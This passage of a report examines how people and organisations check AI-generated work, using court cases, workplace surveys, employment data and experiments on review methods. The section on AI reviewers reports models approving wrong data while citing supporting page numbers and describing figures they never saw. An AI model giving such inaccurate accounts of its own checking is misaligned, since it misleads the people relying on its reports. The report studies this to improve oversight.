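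The lists also mix different kinds of cases. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. Press Gazette's list includes the Australian news site Crikey, which took down a series of articles because the writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for editing. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) drew 117 American cases involving lawyers or their staff from Charlotin's database, but had to remove two in which people had represented themselves and one duplicate. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that Charlotin's database covers only what courts explicitly detected and that its collection methods are not openly documented. Some entries name no AI tool, so the database can't show whether current models still invent cases as often as older ones did.

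Accounts of which check failed usually come from the people who failed to make it. Three of the four lawyers in Goble's article blamed a draft, and one of the three, in Massachusetts, also blamed typographical errors and then the flu. Deloitte first described invented books as titles that did not fully match. Tadros and Karp report that the firm's internal review attributed the errors to human mistakes and reached no conclusion about whether staff had used AI incorrectly, although Deloitte had told the government that AI tools had probably contributed. These explanations may be partly true, but a company that wants to fix its review process should not rely on them.

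The record's most serious gap is successful checks, because it mostly shows the errors that reviewers missed. If a junior lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, no court hears about it. Tobitt mentions that editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication, but only a few of these cases become public.

Scientific conferences could fill this gap more easily than most organisations. GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS already has a denominator, at least for one kind of error, but it covered only accepted papers. A conference could run the same scan on every first submission and again on the final versions. The difference would show how many invented references authors and reviewers had removed. Rejected papers would complicate the comparison, but the conference could leave them out.

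## What surveys and employment data show about changing roles

Surveys can record successful checks that case reports leave out, if people remember them and answer honestly. Employment data show whether firms still hire the beginners who would later become reviewers.

### What workers say about checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells AI assistants for office work. Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of them, by which they mostly meant setting a clear goal, improving the request or checking that the answer met their standards.

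For each example, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from one to five. With each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task, the odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high. With each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, the odds were about 30% higher, and confidence in their ability to judge the AI's answer had a similar link. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude that the effect of confidence depends on what people are confident about. However, the survey can't show whether people think less because they trust the AI or trust it most on simple tasks that need little thought.

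In their written explanations, participants described spending less time finding information and more time checking it, and less time solving problems and more time fitting the AI's solutions into their own work. One lawyer said that ChatGPT tends to make things up to agree with the user's point, so checking its legal research took valuable time.

But in 55% of the examples where the question applied, people said that evaluating the work took less effort with AI than without it, and in 16% they said it took more. The AI may have made evaluation easier, or people may have done less of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer.

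The most common reason people gave for not thinking critically was trust in the AI, which 83 mentioned. Another 58 said they couldn't judge the answer, often because they didn't know the subject, 55 thought the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and so had little time to think about the result. One woman who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking to another part of her team. That can work if those colleagues know they are expected to check, but the furniture company's director assumed the manager had already done so.

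### Work that the recipient has to fix

When people pass on AI output without checking it, the recipients have to check it themselves. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), in Harvard Business Review, introduced the term "workslop" for AI output that "masquerades as good work" but has too little substance to help anyone get the task done. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to deal with.

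BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month. Both figures also depend on people's memory of how long they spent on each case.

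Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, uses the survey as an example of eye-catching numbers that rest on shaky methods. One weakness is the definition, which requires recipients to judge both that the work is poor and that AI produced it, and they may get either wrong. Someone who receives a long, empty report from a colleague may well assume that AI wrote it. The survey also has no comparable figure for poor work that people wrote themselves, so the 40% doesn't show that AI has increased the total amount of poor work. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since it presents its own coaching platform as the remedy on the same page as the findings.

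The survey could also have missed a lot of poor work, because recipients could report only the faults they noticed. A director who believes a wrong forecast, for example, doesn't count it as workslop. According to BetterUp, about half of the recipients who did notice thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable. Passing on unchecked output therefore hurts the sender's reputation only when a colleague notices the faults.

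Harvard Business Review returned to the subject in June 2026. According to Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, it warned that over-reliance on AI leads to "knowledge decay", as poor output causes hours of rework, erodes trust and worsens decisions. A single survey of people who receive such output can't establish lasting damage. Researchers would have to follow the same companies over several years.

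### Three polls and who ran them

Polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how much AI output goes unchecked. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) describes a Censuswide poll for O'Reilly, a training company. *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026) covers another by Use.AI, and HR Dive reports one by Connext Global.

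| Who ran or paid for the poll | Whom they asked | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | 2,000 UK workers | 24% verify the AI's answers |
| Use.AI | 8,316 adults | 34% pass on AI work unchecked |
| Connext Global | 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work | 4% rarely do any follow-up work on AI output |

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 75% of Americans said they checked at least some of the time. These results may not conflict, because the questions differ. A worker who looks up important figures but sends routine emails without rereading them could truthfully report checking in one poll and not checking in another. In the Use.AI poll, 58% of people also said they had no rules for checking, so many of them have no shared definition of a check.

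People probably overstate how much they check. Few want to admit to carelessness, and someone who skims a report may sincerely call that a check. Before participants answered, Lee and colleagues showed them examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code. The examples helped people recognise what they did but may have suggested what they ought to say. The pressure is stronger at work. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* describes a JobAssist poll in which 39% of workers had drawn their managers' attention to AI use that they didn't believe had helped, and 34% had held back negative feedback about AI.

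Careless reviewers notice fewer errors, so they will report fewer. When a company asks its staff how often AI is wrong, the lowest estimates may come from those who check its work least carefully.

Companies that sell training or review tools have the opposite incentive, because more errors mean more customers. They choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. O'Reilly's poll found that 39% of workers had acted on a wrong or unsuitable AI answer, but this is weak evidence of the error rate. If each worker asked AI one question every working day and acted on a bad answer once in 500 questions on average, 39% would have done so at least once after a year of 250 working days. A much worse tool that people seldom use could produce the same figure.

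Polls on time spent checking AI have similar problems, but they consistently show that it is substantial. The business publication Founder Reports surveyed 2,052 Americans who use AI at work every week. According to Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort*, 31.6% of them spend at least three hours a week instructing, overseeing, checking and fixing AI, and 8.4% spend more than ten. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now* mentions a company in a Culture Amp survey where staff saved 11 hours a week with AI and spent 6.4 of them managing it. The remaining 4.6 hours are a smaller share of the time saved than in Workday's survey, but this is one company's estimate.

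### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used anonymous records of several million workers from ADP, a company that processes payrolls for American firms with over 26 million workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far an LLM could in principle take over their tasks, whether or not workers actually used one. They reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had remained stable.

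Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an August revision with data up to June, found that employment of young workers had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and risen about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were about 89 by June 2026, 19% fewer than the roughly 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

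The paper's headline figure was 13% in its first version, then 16%, and is now 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first two include the adjustment for firms and the latest is a plain comparison. By the plain measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in about a year. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to choices of method.

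The records do not show widespread AI layoffs. Total employment in the sample grew about 6%, and even the most exposed occupations grew about 4%. Young people in exposed jobs are not leaving them more often than before, and the gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where, according to data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.

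Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for the same pattern inside firms. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 adopters employed about 16% of the workers in the data. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopters fell about 9% relative to other firms over the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing as before.

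Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also showed a fall of about 9%, so a bad year for the adopting firms as a whole can't explain it. Slower hiring again accounts for most of the change. The method misses firms whose employees use AI but which haven't posted such an advertisement, so it probably understates the effect.

The decline began only months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. They can't test this directly, but if they are right and firms expected too much of AI, the decline could be temporary.

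### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that stop expanding stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the slower employment growth for young workers in occupations more exposed to AI. Growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and 17.8 points lower after they controlled for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

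This test isn't conclusive, because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction. It may not capture how the 2022 increases affected offices. But a separate test by Hosseini and Lichtinger supports its result, finding no sign that juniors at adopting firms respond differently to interest-rate changes.

Another possibility is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this since. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious,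 changes the result little.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies may value beginners less when they can't train them in person, and many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap of about 15 points after accounting for remote work, but other economists, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.

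Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap most, from 18 points to nine, which is close to what could arise by chance. Part of the gap may be due to the pandemic, because exposed occupations employ many graduates, and recent graduates may have learned less when it disrupted their studies. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a plausible range.

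The most serious doubt is about the sample, because ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in those records but only two in the American Community Survey, a national government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of the revision, traces the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration. The economists present their results as descriptive, not causal. The slowdown among ADP's clients is well documented, but its size across the country and how much AI contributed to it remain uncertain.

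European evidence is just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Munich found a 14% fall in full-time employment among Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The institute warns that smaller age groups and longer education may be partly responsible. In France, Bertheau, who worked on the study, reports in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026) that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The French figures count new hires, which can fall much faster than the number of people in work.

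Eurofound, an EU agency, found no such pattern across the 27 member states. Infobae reports that the share of young recruits who entered occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Hiring slowed after 2022, but by about the same proportion for people aged 15 to 29 as for those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound's age range may hide an effect on beginners, because in the American records the gap is large for workers aged 22 to 25 and much smaller for those aged 26 to 30. Eurofound also looked at actual AI use instead of exposure, and an average over 27 countries can conceal what is happening in two of them.

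### What the remaining jobs ask for

There is little data on jobs that AI has created. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers on the subject in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI or checking that a company's AI complies with the rules. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI, and 9% said they had won an AI-related promotion. Dixon, who runs a consultancy on responsible AI, paid for the poll with a grant from his college and money from his professional account.

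Six per cent of the sample is about 75 people, and the poll doesn't show how many of them review AI output. It also can't count the people most affected in the payroll studies, because a graduate whom a company would have hired in 2021 hasn't lost a job to AI and will probably never know that the vacancy might have existed.

The new work is easier to see inside existing jobs. Boston 25 News cites a 2025 report by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which 59% of the new tasks chatbots created for workers involved putting AI into use or overseeing it, and the other 41% involved using it productively.

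Entry-level jobs may also demand more. According to Newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, the consultancy PwC found that entry-level advertisements in exposed fields are seven times as likely as in 2019 to ask for skills that employers used to expect of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking. That could mean a rise from 10% to 70% of advertisements or from 1% to 7%, which would affect beginners very differently.

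In their analysis of tasks, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the tasks AI can do became less common in junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI, but senior tasks did not measurably move into those advertisements. Employers may therefore be asking beginners for senior skills without giving them senior work. This is only one way to reconcile the two analyses, which cover different advertisements and measure different things.

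### Where future reviewers come from

Hosseini and Lichtinger give debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples of early-career work. People also learn to check work by doing these tasks. A trainee who reads 200 contracts for a senior lawyer learns what a faulty clause looks like, and the senior lawyer catches what the trainee misses. If AI reads the contracts, the firm still needs someone to check its work, but it no longer has the job that taught people how. The trainees it does hire may also learn less, as some of the experiments on learning with AI suggest.

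Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice and mentoring. Employment of young people has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young people disappears after adjusting for education, so it is weak evidence about the cause. But reviewers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, such as the furniture company analyst's habit of looking for repeated order numbers.

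Each company has a reason to leave training to others. By not hiring a beginner, it saves a salary immediately, while the loss comes years later and falls partly on competitors who would have hired some of its trainees. Meanwhile, companies that want experienced staff to review more work, such as Amazon with its planned approval rule for AI-assisted changes, rely on people trained a decade ago.

A shortage of reviewers would build up slowly. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, half of them become reviewers after five years, and each reviewer then works for 25 years. The profession has 1,250 reviewers. If it cuts its intake by 19%, it will have about 48 fewer reviewers after ten years, a 4% drop that few employers would notice. Even if it then restores its intake, the shortfall will double over the next five years, because the new reviewers in those years will come from the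 reduced intakes of the previous five.

This might not happen, because AI may help some beginners learn faster, as it seems to have done in call centres, and professions may need fewer reviewers if machines can check more of the work. But they could also need more reviewers, since AI produces more work to review. None of the employment studies counts reviewers or measures how well anyone checks, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

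The payroll records show no shortage of experienced reviewers so far. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations has grown about 10% since late 2022. If companies were competing for scarce reviewers, pay for experienced staff in exposed jobs should be rising faster than pay for other workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure, although their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in these jobs.

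## Which ways of checking work better

Reviewers' time is limited, so companies need to know which kinds of check find the most errors per hour. Researchers have tested several methods, but mostly on different tasks and with different people, so nobody can rank them on a single scale.

### Pointing reviewers to likely errors

One remedy is to show people where to look. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a test of this by the consultancy Accenture and researchers at MIT. The firm gave 140 of its research professionals 70 hours each to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They could use as much as they liked of drafts from ChatGPT.

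Some participants saw the drafts with coloured highlights. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue showed things from the prompt that the draft had left out, and purple marked text that was probably right because it matched the prompt and other sources. McLaughlin's *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* reprints the article by Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT and six colleagues that reports the results.

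| What people saw | Omissions they found | Extra time on the two summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 17% | |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No clear difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% and 61% |

Highlights helped less with wrong statements. People without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second. Marking text that was probably right took a lot of time and had no visible benefit.

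Accenture built the tool and employed four of the seven authors. The tool was a prototype, and people had helped to place the highlights, so a fully automatic version might mark the wrong passages more often. Afterwards, the three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they now knew what errors to look for, even though some had missed most of the omissions and others had found about half.

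The main risk of highlighting is that unmarked text looks safe. Suppose a reviewer without highlights catches half of all errors. With highlights, they catch 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones, because they skim the rest. The tool helps only if it marks more than about 43% of the errors. The reviewer catches 69% of all errors if it marks 70% of them, but only 41% if it marks 30%. The errors it misses are also likely to be the less obvious ones.

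Gosline and colleagues left some planted errors unmarked, but the article gives no separate result for them, so it doesn't show whether the highlights made people less careful with the unmarked text. *HoT* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It tested answers in which an LLM highlighted the facts it had used. People checked these answers faster and recognised 84% of the correct ones, but only 55% of the wrong ones, which is little better than chance.

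A list of error types tells reviewers what to look for without suggesting that any passage is safe. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged an LLM's answers to questions about research. At first they caught invented citation details only by chance, as when one expert noticed mistakes in their own name. Once they had a list of error types, five experts found invented details. The group was small, and because the experts used the list in a second round, practice may explain part of the improvement. Setting out an analysis in separate steps, as Virk and Liu did for their marketers, may also help by showing reviewers what to check.

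### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Some people decided for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups relied on wrong suggestions less than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, so employees may look for ways around them.

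Deciding before seeing the AI's output is less likely to help people who already trust themselves too much. In one version of the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 35 radiologists judged cases without AI and then again with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

Having to explain a decision can also make a reviewer think after seeing the suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this on a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it, under instructions to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had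 to write a reason.

| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance. If rejecting a sound suggestion counts as a false alarm, the review formula gives a break-even point of about 35% for students who only decided and 19% for those who gave reasons. Giving reasons therefore made the students better reviewers, but if fewer than about one suggestion in five were flawed, students who gave reasons would still do worse than if they had accepted everything.

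Writing reasons raised the median time for the eight decisions from two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything. The extra time may account for some of the benefit. Requiring students to click on each suggestion separately didn't help, since 31% of them accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a group who could accept everything at once.

The reasons students gave also show that some of the checking was shallow. Many wrote only that a suggestion was "reasonable" or "worth adding". Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 18 rejected it only because it did not fit their argument. Those 18 might well have accepted it if it had supported their argument. So a company that asks reviewers for reasons should ask for something specific, such as where they confirmed the main figure.

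Tao and colleagues asked students to give a reason whichever way they decided. That probably matters, because Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more errors when only those who flagged an error had to do extra work. A company that asks reviewers to justify rejections but not approvals will probably get more approvals.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

A company can let the AI handle some cases alone and give the rest to people, instead of improving how people review the AI's answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues worked out how to divide cases this way in radiology, where their AI system's predictions had not improved diagnoses on average. The system estimated the probability of each condition from a chest X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, but its predictions made them 4% slower. The predictions improved the radiologists' diagnoses when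 the system was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when it was unsure.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with radiologists working alone, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly mistakes and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. The researchers estimated these results from the experiment's data and did not test the arrangement in a hospital.

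One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar argument in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar said that radiology was "stuck between distrust and dependence" and called for separate roles for AI and radiologists.

This was predictive AI, which estimates the probability of a condition and writes no report. The researchers warn that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. A second experiment, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, comes closer to testing generative AI. In 2024 they had people recruited online judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The table shows the share of correct judgments under five arrangements.

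| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either. Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest hardly improved the results. The researchers also projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining its estimates with what they had learned about people's responses. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements but be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

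The result doesn't transfer directly to a sales forecast. A forecast contains dozens of figures and assumptions, and an LLM doesn't normally give a reliable probability of error for each. It can also express confidence when the file lacks the relevant information, as with the retailer who had left. But the radiologists did diagnose better with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. So a company could divide the forecast by who has the information, with software adding up the orders and sales staff listing the customers they expect to gain or lose. The forecast would then not depend on someone remembering the departing retailer while reading the AI's version.

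### Having AI check AI

An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and it can read everything. In 2024 OpenAI showed how useful one could be with CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 and trained to find faults in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared the model's reviews with those of other programmers from the same group. These reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

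CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than the programmers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some did not know particular Python packages. They also wrote that some people could surely outperform the models.

The model also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer reviews tended to include more real bugs but also more false alarms. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered what the model had found. The team would probably also have missed a bug that the model missed.

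People may benefit less from a good AI critic than its accuracy suggests, even now that the best models are far ahead of GPT-4. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an LLM identified 90% of false political headlines, yet people who saw its fact checks did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people did help. In the more recent experiment on debt cases, however, an AI assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate.

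An AI reviewer may also check very little unless someone tells it to. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the numbers and claims with the results, tables and figures. They also scored rejected papers 7 or more out of 10, while human reviewers had given those papers 3.4 on average. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

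Alharbi used two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so these detection rates are weak evidence of how well the best current models find errors. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors. The effect of the instruction is more likely to hold for newer models, because a model given an ordinary peer review task is mostly being asked for an opinion and has little reason to check every number.

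An AI's confident report that everything is correct is weak evidence that it checked. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which an LLM reviewed a table of data from published studies that contained deliberate mistakes. The model approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed that two columns had been swapped and two rows had been swapped, which together put wrong data in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells.

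An AI reviewer can also miss the same errors as the AI that did the work, for example when both answer the same business request or use the same incomplete file. Both may have picked up the same mistake in training. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model, giving the reviewer the original records and extra facts, and asking it a different question.

Checking with a different model helps with only some errors. In Alharbi's audit, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers when it had only the text, while Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither found any of the places where Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend, such as accuracy getting worse instead of better.

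A person's suspicion can also help the AI find errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve responses that contained planted errors. The model dealt with the error in 82% of responses without help, and in 91% after a short user-style comment that pointed to the problem without correcting it. The manager who thinks that 12% looks high could get more from the model by telling it so than by asking it to check the forecast again. She would still need to look at the evidence it gives, because a model can also invent a problem that fits her suspicion.

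### Output that is easier to check

Reviewers can check AI-generated work more quickly if the person requesting it asks for something checkable from the start. For statements of fact, that means a link to the exact passage in the source. The link helps only if someone opens it, and in the fact-checking experiment people clicked the search link beside each statement just 36% of the time.

Checkers also have to compare the passage with the claim, because an answer based on a real document can still go beyond what the document says. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on questions about a supplied set of documents, and all three sometimes added things that the documents did not support. Faulty answers from Gemini contained four such additions on average. Most of the additions the researchers found were more than harmless wording.

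For calculations, the requester can write tests before seeing the result. The code for regional sales counted some orders twice and lost another because the customer file had two entries for Birch and none for Dale. Counting rows exposed the problem, since five orders went in and six came out. But if Birch had placed only one order, the duplicate and the lost order would have cancelled out, with four orders in and four out. A better test is that every order number comes out exactly once:

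```python
assert sorted(sales["order_id"]) == sorted(orders["order_id"])
```

The program stops if an order is missing or appears twice. Anyone who knows that an order belongs to one region can come up with this rule without understanding the rest of the code. People should write tests before they see the AI's answer, because someone who has already seen a plausible answer may write tests that it passes. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat its misunderstanding, so a person should supply at least the rule or a few answers they already know.

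Some mistakes get through every test because they are in the data. Recalculating the result from different information can reveal them. If the manager asks for the same calculation in a spreadsheet, it will repeat the error because it uses the same customer file. If she adds up the warehouse's deliveries by region instead, Birch's orders will be counted in the region where they were delivered. The two totals won't match exactly, because some orders are still in transit, but a difference as large as $350 against $700 would be obvious.

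Computer-checked proofs offer the strongest guarantee. A mathematician or an AI writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. People can trust the proof without reading it, however long it is and however unreliable the AI that wrote it. They still need to read the statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes it, not that it is what they meant to prove.

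In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, or "blow-up", when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can happen without any outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Both proofs are correct, but they establish different theorems, and someone who knew only that a computer had accepted a proof of blow-up could not tell which theorem had been proved.

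The same problem can arise in ordinary software. Suppose the furniture company wants a guarantee that a discount can never make a price negative, and an AI produces this:

```lean
theorem price_ok (price discount : Nat) : 0 ≤ price - discount :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof. But `Nat` means the whole numbers from zero upwards, and in Lean subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 80 is 0 and the theorem is true whatever the discount. In the shop's software, 50 − 80 is −30, so the company may pay a customer $30 to take a chair. To catch this, a person needs to understand the theorem's statement and how the shop calculates prices, but not the proof.

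Most office work has no formal statement to prove, and even in mathematics, formal checking isn't universal. About 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### A plan for 200 reports a month

Companies can combine these methods and spend the most time checking where errors do the most harm. Accenture, for example, sorts its own AI projects by risk. Project owners answer four questions at the start, and the answers determine whether a project gets extra oversight (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*).

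In this invented example, a company's staff produce 200 AI-assisted reports a month, and 10% of them contain an error that matters. A full check takes 45 minutes and catches 60% of errors. Reviewers change only what they can show to be wrong, so there are no false alarms. The harm from a missed error is the number of working hours needed to fix it. A company would have to replace these figures with its own.

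| Reports | Number | Harm per missed error | Check | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, summaries, internal updates | 130 | 1 hour | Sample of ten, 30 minutes each | 5 |
| Forecasts and analyses for internal decisions | 50 | 20 hours | Full check of every report | 37.5 |
| Contracts, official filings, reports for customers | 20 | 300 hours | Full check, then two hours with a specialist | 55 |

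If 10% of sets of minutes contain an error, a full check catches 60% of those errors, and each one caught saves an hour, then checking a set would save about four minutes on average. The check takes 45 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile. The same calculation gives a saving of 72 minutes for a forecast, which is more than the check takes, and 18 hours for a contract. After the first check, 4% of all contracts still contain an error. If the specialist catches half of these errors, the sign-off saves another six hours per contract on average and takes two.

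The plan takes 97.5 hours a month. The company loses about 173 hours to the errors it misses, compared with 713 if nobody checked anything. Spending 30 minutes on every report instead would take 100 hours. Even if these shorter checks also caught 60% of errors, the company would lose about 285 hours to the rest.

In a full check, the person who asked for the forecast first writes down roughly what they expect and anything they know that the model wasn't told. Tests then confirm that the code counts every order once. A second AI model gets the original records, a list of things to verify, and the requester's suspicions. Finally, the requester opens the sources for the claims that could change the decision and writes down where they confirmed the main figure. Each step has some evidence or a clear reason behind it, but the studies described here tested the steps separately, so the 60% for the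 full check is a guess.

The specialist should receive the original data and form a view before reading the report, so that the second check doesn't miss the same things as the first.

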